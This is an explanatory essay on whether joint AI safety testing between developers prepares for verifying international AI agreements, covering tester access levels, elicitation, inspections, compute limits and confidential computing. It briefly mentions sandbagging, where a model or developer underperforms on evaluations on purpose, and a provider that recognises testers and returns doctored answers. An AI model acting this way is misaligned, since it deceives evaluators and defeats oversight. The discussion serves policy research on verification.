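# Joint AI safety testing as practice for verifying international agreements

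## What joint safety testing is and what verifying an agreement means

In joint safety testing, two or more organisations test the same AI model, or each other's models, for dangerous abilities or behaviour under agreed terms. Some researchers and policy writers also see it as practice for verifying a treaty on AI. They argue that if AI companies, especially American and Chinese ones, test each other's models now, they will build up the procedures, trained people and mutual familiarity that states will one day need to check whether others are keeping such a treaty. This is the rehearsal claim. It predicts transfer, meaning that what people learn in a joint test will carry over to checking an agreement between states.

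Nobody can test the claim directly, because AI treaties with inspections exist only as drafts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. They made verification a key part of it because the parties do not trust each other.

### What a safety test consists of

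A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A safety test of such a model, usually called an evaluation, uses tasks that stand in for a particular danger. The model might have to find and exploit a software flaw, for example, or correct a failed step in a virology protocol. Testers run the model on each task several times and score the results. Scoring may only require checking whether the exploit worked, or it may need an expert to grade a written answer. The testers then compare the score with a threshold above which the developer or a regulator will treat the model as dangerous and act accordingly.

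Repeated runs matter because a model picks its words partly at random, so it may fail a task on one run and complete it on the next. If a model can carry out a certain attack one time in ten, a tester who tries once will miss the ability 90% of the time. Ten tries will all fail about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), and fifty tries about 0.5% of the time. Two parties who agree on a threshold could therefore still reach different conclusions about the same model unless they also agree on the number of runs.

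Repeating a test does not help if the tester is poor at drawing out what the model can do. This work is called elicitation, and it includes better prompts, extra tools, further training, and software that lets the model act over many steps. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that when testers see only inputs and outputs, the result depends on which of these techniques they use. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the tester failed to elicit it, or that the model or the developer presenting it underperformed on purpose, which is known as sandbagging.

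Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, that even if a model provably scores below some number on a risk evaluation, somebody still has to show that staying below that number makes the world safer.

### How much a tester gets to see

Two teams can run the same tasks on the same model and have very different grounds for confidence, because the developer decides how much access each team gets. Most of the arrangements people discuss fall into four levels of access.

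| Level of access | What the tester can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| API access | Send inputs to the model on the developer's servers and read the outputs | Whether a refusal reflects the model's limits or the developer's safeguards |
| API access with safeguards off | Do the same with a version that has no training to refuse, and with the input and output filters disabled | The model's internal states, and abilities that no prompt happens to bring out |
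| Access to weights and internals | Read and alter the model's internal states, and train it further | How the developer built the model, and what its own tests found |
| Employee-like access | Work inside the developer with its source code, training data and internal test results | Whatever the developer keeps off the systems it opens |

A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Charnock and colleagues use the term black-box for access through inputs and outputs alone, with safeguards on or off, white-box for full access to the internals, and grey-box for access in between. A grey-box tester may, for example, see the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word. This helps with the one-in-ten problem above, since the tester can estimate the chance of a rare answer without sampling until it appears. Testers who are allowed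 to train the model on their own data can also bring out abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't reveal.

Employee-like access does not fit neatly at the top of this ladder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts source code, training data and internal results in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, because a tester could have them without access to the weights. Such access is currently rare. Outside testers often get only API access, and the developer decides how much they get.

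Charnock and colleagues list several reasons for developers to limit testers' access. A tester can use word probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and with enough access to internal states might recover some of the weights. Testers who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Developers can partly address these risks by offering some of the deeper tools through an API, so that the weights never leave their servers, or by bringing testers on site.

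Short deadlines limit testers as much as restricted access does. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum appropriate time for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the private evaluator Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or re-run the ones that failed.

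Cross-testing is the form of joint safety testing in which two developers test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this with models that were already public, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Joint safety testing also covers other arrangements, such as two government institutes examining one company's model together.

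### From a rule to a settled dispute

Verification means gathering evidence that another party to an agreement is keeping it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the aim as greater confidence, which inspectors usually provide by looking for violations. The IAEA, the international agency that inspects civilian nuclear sites, writes in its safeguards glossary that absolute assurance is impossible and that it seeks to give credible assurance.

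Verification begins with a rule that an inspector can, in principle, find to have been kept or broken. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, uses the example of an agreement between the United States and China that neither will carry out a training run above a stated amount of computation unless it declares the run in advance and lets the other side monitor it. An inspector could not check a promise to develop AI responsibly in the same way, so *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims as a separate task.

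The next step is a declaration, in which each party states what it holds or does. In the reference case, each party would list its training runs above the limit, perhaps with the data centres and chips that each run uses. Monitoring then gathers evidence continuously. Baker and colleagues discuss security features inside AI chips, sensors that measure a data centre's power use, taps on the cables between chips, whistleblowers and national intelligence. Many of the technical devices do not exist yet, or nobody has tested them against a determined cheat.

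During an inspection, people visit a site or enter a computer system and compare what they see with the declaration. Someone with authority then decides whether the party kept the rule, broke it, or left too little evidence to tell. Refusing to let inspectors in can itself count against the party. Baker and colleagues observe that a treaty can define non-cooperation as a breach of procedure, and that nuclear inspectors may presume it hides something worse.

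The accused party will often contest a finding, so agreements need a way to settle disputes. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares how existing bodies do this. The American–Russian treaties on strategic nuclear arms sent disagreements to a joint commission of diplomats, officers and technical experts, which could decide only by consensus. The IAEA cannot punish violators itself, but its 35-state Board of Governors can refer a case to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions. Work on AI verification has so far focused less on what happens after a finding. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement mechanisms, stops at detecting a violation. It leaves the response to later research, as well as how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

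A rule can also refer directly to a safety test. In one example from Baker and colleagues, developers would have to test every future frontier model for how much it widens access to weapons of mass destruction, and could not deploy it at scale until they had dealt with any unmanageable risk the tests revealed. Under such a rule, running a safety test would be part of the inspection, and this is where joint testing and treaty verification come closest to being the same activity.

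### Correct declarations and complete ones

A declaration can misdescribe an item it lists or leave an item out. To check that it is correct, inspectors compare each listed item with the facts. Checking that it is complete is much harder, because they have to search for missing items and the declaration doesn't tell them where to look.

For two decades the IAEA concentrated on checking declared nuclear material at declared sites, until the discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme in 1991. It then began strengthening its ability to check whether states had declared everything, and in 1997 its board approved a model agreement that gives inspectors access to more information and more places. In states with full safeguards, the agency now tries to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

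Baker and colleagues make the same distinction for AI, between declared and undeclared activity. Declared activity is the large-scale computing a state has reported, by which they mean thousands of AI chips running for months. Inspectors would have to establish that the state's models came from the training runs it described and have the properties it claims. Undeclared activity is any model, training run or computing site that a party has not reported. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for the work done in every known data centre and satisfy themselves that nobody has a hidden one, or a large stock of chips scattered across many small sites.

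A safety test answers only one of these questions: whether the tested model has the properties its developer claims. A company could pass every test honestly while training a more dangerous model elsewhere. The tester would need other evidence even to know that the tested model is the one the company deploys.

### Who does each job

In cross-testing, the staff of two companies do nearly everything. A contract sets which models are tested, for how long and with what access, and what either side may publish. Charnock and colleagues mention non-disclosure agreements and written rules of engagement among the usual legal protections for outside testing. The host company makes claims about its model, the visiting company's staff test those claims, and the two companies settle disagreements by talking or, in principle, in court. Either company can decline to take part unless a law requires the test.

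A treaty would give these jobs to people with legal powers. The inspectors might work for the other state, as they did under the nuclear arms treaties, when an American agency trained the inspectors who went to Russia and escorted the Russians who came to the United States. They might instead work for an international body such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which can send a challenge inspection at one member's request, within 12 hours of notice. The inspected state has no right to refuse. The inspectors would also have to assume a more capable opponent than a company's test team normally does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows for states that spend billions of dollars on evading the checks.

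Government institutes that test AI models, such as Britain's, fall between these arrangements. Their staff are public servants, but they often need a developer's consent to see a model before its release.

### Red lines, managed access and Track II

A red line is an agreed limit on what AI systems may do or be able to do. It can concern behaviour (no system may copy itself to outside computers without permission) or ability (no system may be able to guide a novice through making a nerve agent). Limits on ability are harder to test, because testers must show that no form of prompting would bring the ability out. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggests early-warning thresholds at capability levels that indicate a model may be close to a red line, so that stricter checks begin before anyone crosses it. Proposals differ on when states should negotiate red lines. Brookings' *How the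 US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would wait until gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University, proposes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* to build the technical means of checking first, so that the two countries need less trust, though she expects the placement of red lines to remain contentious.

Managed access is inspection under agreed rules that let inspectors answer their question while the host shields unrelated secrets. In arms control, for example, the host may cover equipment that has no bearing on the treaty. An agreement can fail if secrets aren't protected. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the ban on biological weapons out of concern for proprietary information. In AI, the secrets are mainly the weights, training data and code, and managed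 access would let an inspector run an agreed test on a model without being able to copy it. Other industries already use some of the measures this would require, such as escorts, supervised reading rooms, and accounts that expire. Dong also points to cryptographic methods that can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about the weights or data.

Track II talks are unofficial talks between experts from different countries. The participants cannot bind anyone, so they are freer to work through technical questions that officials are not ready to take up. IFP, an American think tank, recommended that the US government use its official 2026 AI dialogue with China to begin discussing which verification technologies the two countries would use, and whether they would audit each other or have a third party do it.

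## The argument that testing together now prepares for treaty checks

IFP's recommendation goes no further than talks between officials. Under the rehearsal claim, engineers would start practising for treaty checks by testing each other's models before such talks had produced any results.

1. The United States, China and perhaps other states will at some point want rules on frontier AI that they can check.
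2. Some of that checking will consist of things people already do in a joint test, such as running agreed tasks on a model that belongs to somebody else without learning its owner's secrets.
3. Doing these things now leaves behind procedures, trained people and familiarity with the other side, which all take time to build.
4. Whoever eventually checks the treaty will be able to take these over.

If all four hold, joint testing now would let states check a treaty sooner, or more reliably, than if they started with nothing.

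Baker and colleagues think states could plausibly come to want such rules, though this is a guess about politics. Rival powers have cooperated quickly after a scare, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis, and a terrorist attack carried out with AI might have the same effect. They say the parties would insist on checks because a state that restrains only its own developers weakens its own industry and remains exposed to the dangerous systems that others build.

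An inspector's work would most resemble a joint test under a treaty that requires safety tests. If the treaty instead limits the size of training runs, inspectors will mostly examine data centres and chips, and years of testing models will have taught them little about that.

A testing protocol that stays in a company's files is no use to a treaty inspector who has never seen it. So it matters who keeps the protocols and results after a joint test, and how they would reach the inspectors.

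### Procedures

If two developers agree to test each other's models for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, they must first write down which version of the model the visitors will get, how many attempts the model has at each task, which tools the visitors may give it, and what counts as success. They also need rules to protect the host's weights and the visitors' test questions, since a developer who has seen the questions could train its model on the answers. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, mention early experiments suggesting that testers can keep their questions private inside a secure testing environment. A joint test would show whether that still works under the conditions set by the host's lawyers and security staff.

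Two teams testing the same model may get different results. The host might find that the model completes an attack in 5% of attempts, while the visitors find 30%. The teams compare logs and find that the visitors allowed the model more steps, or that the visitors' grader gave credit for partial success. They choose one method and write it into the protocol, along with a rule for the next disagreement, such as a rerun with both teams watching. They also agree on a report format that shows the number of attempts and the settings next to every score. After a few rounds, the protocol contains rules that neither team would have thought of in advance.

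*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a paper on what AI can borrow from older treaties, notes that nuclear verification uses physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Research into the internals of AI models, it argues, does not yet yield evidence that all AI experts would accept. Joint tests can partly fill this gap. If two teams with different employers follow the same instructions and get the same score, neither can easily dismiss the score as the other's invention.

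When the exercise ends, the protocol belongs to the two companies, and their contract may forbid them to share it. Before a treaty body could use it, the companies would have to publish it or pass it to someone who will keep it up to date, such as a government testing institute. Negotiators would then have to accept it as a starting text. The handover is easier when the protocol is built into software, because anyone who installs the software also gets its way of recording and scoring runs. An international network of government AI institutes ran a pilot test with software that its British and Singaporean members had built.

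Negotiators may be harder to persuade. Bucknall and colleagues see little risk of leaking secrets by drafting shared protocols together, since these mostly record common knowledge, but they warn that states and companies tend to use international standard-setting to advance their own interests. Officials in Beijing might see a protocol by two American companies as an American product, and officials in Washington would have the same doubts about a Chinese one. Both would be more likely to accept a protocol that an American and a Chinese developer had already argued over and worked out together.

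### Personnel

Testers learn some things that never get written into a protocol. Someone who has spent a month trying to get a rival's model to perform well knows how unfamiliar systems fail, which requests the host's security team will refuse, and whom to call when an account stops working. The host's staff mainly learn how to receive testers without revealing more than they agreed to.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes that few people have expertise in both AI and auditing, because assessing the risks of AI is such a new occupation. The paper describes this shortage as an obstacle to auditing a single national project that the US government might run to build highly capable AI. An international inspectorate would have to recruit from the same small group.

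Experience from joint testing stays with the individual testers, who may leave for a start-up or go back to research. For a treaty body to use it, governments would have to hire former testers, borrow them from companies, or have them train officials. The other state would also have to accept any testers sent as inspectors, and it might well refuse someone who had recently worked for a competitor of the company under inspection. Training officials avoids that problem, but the officials would not gain all of the testers' experience.

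Such people could work in institutions that have already been proposed. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests setting up a verification project in one of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, possibly Sandia, which already does research on verification. The project would be separate from the main AI project and have looser security clearance, making it easier for foreign partners to join. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a standing dialogue between the two countries in which technical officials and industry representatives would sit in working groups together. The dialogue would focus mainly on risks and incidents, and the laboratory project on new technology, but either could bring company testers into contact with the officials who may one day draft a treaty's inspection rules.

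There is some evidence that unofficial contacts help start official ones, though they don't always sustain them. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, write that the Track II talks Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019 helped lay the groundwork for the US and Chinese governments' meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. But according to Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety"), the governments then held no formal dialogue on AI for two years, until Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start one.

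### Familiarity

Inspectors will often come across something odd, such as a gap in a log or a score that drops over two days. Baker and colleagues observe that verification methods often rely on random sampling and approximation, so inspectors may struggle to tell a small violation from statistical noise. An inspector who knows how the other side normally works has a better idea of which oddities are routine.

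Joint tests can teach inspectors how often honest hosts have gaps in their logs, which affects how suspicious a gap should make them. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that the host is cheating, and that a cheating host's logs would have a gap in half of all inspections. If they believe that honest hosts have gaps in only 5% of inspections, finding one raises their estimate of cheating to about 53%. If earlier joint tests have taught them that the rate for honest hosts is 20%, the same gap raises the estimate to only about 22%. In the first case they may accuse the host of a violation, and in the second they will probably just ask for the missing log.

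Familiarity can also make inspectors more suspicious. If joint tests had shown that honest hosts' logs are always complete, a single gap would be alarming. The host also learns what inspectors regard as normal, so a host that wanted to cheat could keep its violation within those limits.

People who take part in a joint test learn what normal behaviour looks like, but most of that knowledge stays in their heads. A treaty body could inherit it if the testers wrote down each oddity and how they explained it, and if both companies let the body read the notes. Even then, the knowledge would go out of date, because developers rebuild their systems often and a normal error rate for one model may be suspicious in its successor. Of the things a joint test leaves behind, this knowledge is probably the hardest to pass on.

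It also matters what the parties come to trust. When Bucknall and colleagues say that joint work on verification could build mutual trust, they mean trust in the resulting tools, which would make states likelier to use them. The editor's summary of Xiao's article expresses a similar hope that dialogue can build "technical confidence" between the two countries. A host can trust a measuring device without knowing or liking the people who bring it. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes furthest, arguing that a system for adversaries must be designed from the bottom up around their lack of trust. If engineers achieved that, inspectors would need much less familiarity with their hosts, but they would still need some, because devices break, samples come out odd by chance, and somebody has to decide whether an alarm means cheating.

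### Why start before there is a treaty

The reason to rehearse now is that verification takes years to develop, and a crisis may not leave that long. Baker and colleagues contrast nuclear arms control, whose specialists have had decades to refine their methods, with large-scale AI, which has had intense attention from policymakers only since 2023. They expect that investment, pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to defeat proposed methods will determine whether states one day find "a few nascent options or many tried-and-tested technologies".

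Hastings-Woodhouse cites two rough estimates of how long some of the hardware would take. A RAND study found that controls built into AI chips may take several years to develop and deploy, and another team estimated that a prototype of a more flexible device would need around 18 months of concerted work. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that their preferred way of slowing the automation of AI research will be impossible to implement without preparation now. They aren't sure that slowing down would be worth the downsides, so they recommend only steps that have few downsides or bring clear benefits even if the danger never arrives. One of these is faster development of verification technology for parties that distrust each other.

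Delay may also make the task harder. Scher and colleagues consider their draft agreement technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it. These advances also complicate early rehearsal, since a protocol written for this year's models may fit the models of 2030 badly. Rules for handling secrets and settling disputes should last longer than the test tasks.

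Others see less need to wait for technology. The report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* accepts that many of the ideal tools are not yet feasible, but argues that states can often grant access instead, for example by letting inspectors into data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could check some agreements with existing hardware, while others would need major investment. Baker and colleagues themselves describe programmes to protect and reward whistleblowers as ready to implement.

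These estimates are weak evidence for joint testing in particular, because their long lead times are for chips and other devices, which companies do not develop by testing each other's models. The case for preparing people early is stronger if states use physical inspections to make up for missing devices, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests. They would then need many more inspectors at short notice, and inspectors take time to gain experience.

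### Who makes the claim, and how much of it

Most writers who come close to arguing that joint testing is practice for treaty checks defend a related claim instead. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes to try out verification methods, which might include ways to run tests confidentially. They suggest running the pilots through voluntary commitments by companies and collaborations with government AI institutes. They stress that having good tests and being able to verify compliance are quite different problems, since a party with perfect tests might still be unable to run them without exposing secrets.

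Bucknall and colleagues ask what rivals can safely do together. They examine shared protocols, shared infrastructure, evaluations, and research on verification mechanisms. For each, they consider whether cooperation might speed up dangerous AI progress in general, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or create opportunities for sabotage. They judge cooperation on verification mechanisms and protocols to be less challenging than cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations, but add that rivals need not avoid the harder areas.

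Their reasoning depends on how much each activity reveals. Verification mostly confirms or refutes a claim that the other side has already made, so the parties can limit what inspectors learn. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for instance, countries fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Verification still has risks. An inspector in a data centre may learn about its hardware and security, and a partner could hide a back door in a jointly built device to fake compliance later. Evaluations, by contrast, are meant to produce new information, and a rival could apply the testers' elicitation techniques to its own models. Testing for cyberattack skills may require sensitive knowledge, and a joint test may require giving the partner privileged access to the model and the testing systems.

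This complicates the claim that joint testing is a rehearsal for treaty checks. Rivals could test for false or biased content, or build a benchmark together, at fairly low risk, but that would be poor practice for inspecting a red line on weapons. The exercises that would teach inspectors the most would also give the other side the most to exploit. Bucknall and colleagues leave the specific benefits of cooperation in each area to later research, so they do not settle whether the practice would be worth that risk. They also do not claim that companies' tests would prepare anyone to check compliance with a treaty.

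Some proposals ask for less than joint testing. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that sharing approaches to testing for dangerous new capabilities is one of the most valuable things that could come out of American-Chinese engagement on AI. He considers such discussions "delicate but doable", delicate because working out how to test for a capability can come close to working out how to build it. Experts could exchange methods without either side giving the other access to a model. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) recommends starting without a formal treaty and with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each country could run the same tests on the same models at home and compare scores. This would be good practice for settling disputed results but would give almost no practice in managed access, because the host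 would have no weights to protect.

The November 2026 paper by Shih and colleagues, written by American, Chinese and other researchers for the Safe AI Forum, supports preparing together before there is a treaty. They want to encourage mutual learning in preparation for AI systems that may need "more ambitious approaches to managing risk", and they discuss how the United States and China could research verification mechanisms that both would trust. They say that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take further research, testing, and contact with public authorities and industry. The testing they call for is of verification arrangements, so the paper is good support for joint preparation but only indirect support for cross-testing.

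On the Chinese side, Dong comes closer to this argument. She wants the means of checking built before the two countries trust each other, citing Cold War arms control, and favours safety assessments based on tests that third parties can repeat. If independent testers did this regularly, they would provide much of the preparation for treaty checks that joint testing is meant to provide, without developers having to test each other's systems.

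Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues for funding a field of verification research in which many teams build working systems, each designed to prove a specific claim, so that governments have several options when they need them. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds such systems, so it stands to gain from this funding. One example is the claim that the model running on a set of machines is a particular model that has passed certain tests. A cross-test alone cannot establish this. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of AI chips, in which devices tap the network traffic so that a checker can redo some of the computation and compare results.

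Amodo also describes a testbed run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification mechanisms. The team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. As practice for treaty checks, this has an advantage over most cross-testing because one team is trying to cheat.

The argument has a counterpart in export control. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers ways for the United States to check where its exported AI chips have gone, such as timing a chip's replies to trusted servers at known locations. A late reply suggests that the chip is further away than its owner claims. The paper describes this work as "an opportunity to test the mechanisms" that could later support broader AI agreements, and as worth doing anyway because it strengthens enforcement now. Joint safety tests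 are similarly worthwhile even if no treaty follows, because they can uncover dangerous behaviour in a model.

### What the argument predicts

Hastings-Woodhouse, Amodo, and Bucknall and colleagues all cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists tried out ways of measuring each other's nuclear tests. If AI follows that pattern, some former company testers should become treaty negotiators, inspectors or instructors, and treaty annexes should reuse rules from the early joint exercises on numbers of runs, data handling and disputed results. States whose experts had tested together should also make fewer mistaken accusations, though outsiders may never hear of those that officials settle quietly.

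If joint testing does prepare for treaty checks, some signs would appear well before a treaty. Companies might publish their protocols, or a second pair of developers might start from the first pair's text. Government institutes might recruit people who had worked on cross-tests, and an official American-Chinese exchange might adopt a report format that companies had already used. Evidence against the argument would include each new exercise starting from scratch, protocols staying confidential, or testers moving on to unrelated work. A treaty that limited only chips and data centres would leave the question mostly open, since its inspectors would have little use for experience in testing models.

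There would be stronger evidence that joint testing helped if a treaty annex copied an arbitrary detail from a company protocol, such as an unusual way of grading partial success, or if a negotiator described work that the earlier exercise had saved. If both documents merely specified the number of runs, that would prove little, because any competent negotiator would do so. Comparing countries that tested together with countries that did not would mislead, since those willing to open their models to each other probably had better relations to begin with.

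## What inspectors of an AI agreement would have to check

A cross-test is practice for more of an inspector's work under some agreements than others, depending on what the agreement forbids. The amount differs between a limit on the computation used to train a model, a ban on deploying models with a named dangerous ability, and a restriction on certain research.

Whatever the rule, inspectors have to check both the declared and the undeclared activity that Baker and colleagues distinguish. This means checking four claims: that the declared work happened as described, that the declared models have the required properties, that the known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there is no hidden computing capacity big enough to break the rule. A safety test provides evidence only about the second claim.

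### Six layers of evidence

The evidence for these claims could come from six sources, which Baker and colleagues call layers. Each layer, if complete, could support all four claims by itself, so a cheat who got past one would still have to get past the rest.

| Layer | What inspectors would learn | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | What each chip ran, from records that the chip makes and signs | Some versions are common, but a state could probably get round them, and insecure chips may need replacing |
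| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Engineers still have to design or choose the taps and work out how to analyse the data |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the chips' total activity adds up to the declared work | Needs suitable sensors and a small computing centre that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know and will report | Could start soon, but depends on how many people are in on the cheating and how loyal they are |
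| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Could start soon, but depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | What agents, intercepts and hacking turn up | States already do this, but third parties can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three device-based layers until engineers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reaches a similar view after rating 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative. The ones a treaty would need most, such as counting computation inside the chip and proving cryptographically how a developer trained a model, are the least mature. The paper cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and four more years to get them into enough chips.

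The Oxford Martin report *Verification for International AI Governance* is more hopeful, suggesting that with serious effort states could verify compliance with rules on data-centre AI within a few years. The two estimates are closer than they look, because the Oxford scheme does not depend on a new generation of chips. It uses special-purpose hardware added to data centres and a computing centre that both sides have checked.

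### A limit on training compute

A party breaks this rule if it trains a model with more than the agreed number of operations without declaring the run or getting permission. The EU's AI Act already uses such a threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. But regulators rely on developers' own figures, as Ansari points out, and developers can stay under a threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, continuing to train a finished model, or splitting a run between sites so that no site has to report it. Negotiators would have to decide which of these count towards the total.

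Inspectors at a declared data centre would start with the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart note that states could immediately begin sending inspectors to count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Accounting for what the chips did is harder.

Suppose inspectors check a 90-day period at a site with 10,000 chips, which had 21.6 million chip-hours available (10,000 × 24 × 90). The owner declares work that used 20 million chip-hours, and the inspectors confirm it, leaving 1.6 million unexplained. If a chip does 1.5 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, the unexplained time could have produced 2.4 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of a limit of 10^25 operations. The site cannot have broken the limit alone, but five sites with the same gap could have done so together, which is why Scher and Thiergart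 think inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres.

To confirm the 20 million hours, inspectors could re-run part of the work. The owner would give them the code, the data and snapshots of the model saved during training. The inspectors would pick a random stretch of the run, restart training from the snapshot at its beginning, and check whether they get the snapshot at its end. They would need to do this on machines that the owner trusts not to leak the model and the inspectors trust not to fake the result. Scher and Thiergart say such infrastructure would be hard to achieve.

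Owners could also change their account of past work, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a way to prevent this. A device on the data centre's link to the outside world turns all the traffic into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and stamps it with the time. If inspectors later ask, the owner has to show that the declared work matches the recorded codes. The method can show that a site with the device did no undeclared work, but it isn't designed to find undeclared sites.

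Power meters are less intrusive but provide less direct evidence. In April 2026 Ansari knew of no published study that measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026) gives some figures for an operator who tries to hide a run. Detection was often poor in a single five-minute window, but the method flagged 68% of runs within an hour and all of them within six hours. When the amount of work varied at random, it flagged 44% within an hour and 87% after a day. One variant raised two false alarms in 2,000 runs that contained no training. At that rate, an agency watching 1,000 sites would get about one false alarm a day, and other workloads that resemble training would cause more.

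Inspectors could instead make the breach impractical. Training a model across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, which generating text does not require. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and only a slow link out. Such a group could still serve a text model to customers but could not usefully join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access to check that the links stay slow.

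Finding hidden sites is the hardest part of inspection. Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* and concluded that finding hidden capacity is the first task to become impossible as the amount of computing needed for a breach falls. Satellites reliably spot facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI used public sources to locate the sites that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a state agency would presumably find more. Epoch identified the companies that own 15.7 million of the chips. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify.

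New chips are easier to track because few firms can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if states tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would have to search only for chips that had disappeared before the agreement began. That search would still be large, and testing a model would not help with it.

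### A ban on deploying models with a dangerous ability

A party breaks a deployment ban when it puts a model with the forbidden ability into use, whether it sells access or runs the model for its own purposes. To prove a breach of the red line on guiding a novice through making a nerve agent, for example, inspectors would have to show that a model can do this and that the party is using it. If the rule allows such a model with good enough safeguards, they would need two sets of tests, one with the safeguards off to measure the ability and one with them on to see whether they work.

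Safety tests give inspectors the strongest evidence when the model succeeds at the task being tested. If the visiting team gets the model to produce workable instructions and the host's team can repeat the run, both sides have the same evidence. Inspectors learn much less when the model fails, especially if they tried only a few times.

Scher and Thiergart name three difficulties in testing another country's model: confirming that it is the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and having tests that work. Cross-testers work on the third all the time. For the first two, the proposals rely on confidential computing, a security feature of some AI chips that Baker and colleagues describe. Both sides first read and approve the testing program. The host then supplies the model and the visitors supply their questions, each encrypted so that only the approved program on that particular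 hardware can unlock them. The program runs the tests and releases only a small result, such as pass or fail, with a digital signature that shows which program produced it. Inspectors can then check that the tested weights are the ones the party deploys. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions of this system soon, but doubt that existing chips would withstand attacks by a state with ample resources.

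Disputes would be harder to settle if inspectors received only a pass or fail result. They couldn't compare logs, as two companies can when their scores differ, unless the parties had agreed beforehand to let an independent person open them. Companies could practise this in a cross-test, but they would have to choose to restrict access to the logs in the same way.

Baker and colleagues give three reasons why testing only the AI that the other country sells to the public would not be enough. First, the most worrying uses, such as a state running a model for cyberattacks, may never be public. Second, a dishonest provider might recognise the testers from their questions or internet addresses and send back doctored answers. Third, a test shows how a model behaves but not why, so inspectors could not tell whether a model is open to misuse because its safeguards are poor or because somebody trained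 them away.

### A restriction on research

An agreement to halt progress towards more powerful AI would have to restrict research as well as chips, since better methods let developers do more with the same computing power. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how to check such a restriction and leaves open which research it would cover. A breach might be a few people trying out a new training method. Inspectors would have to look for evidence in their code, experiment logs and answers to questions.

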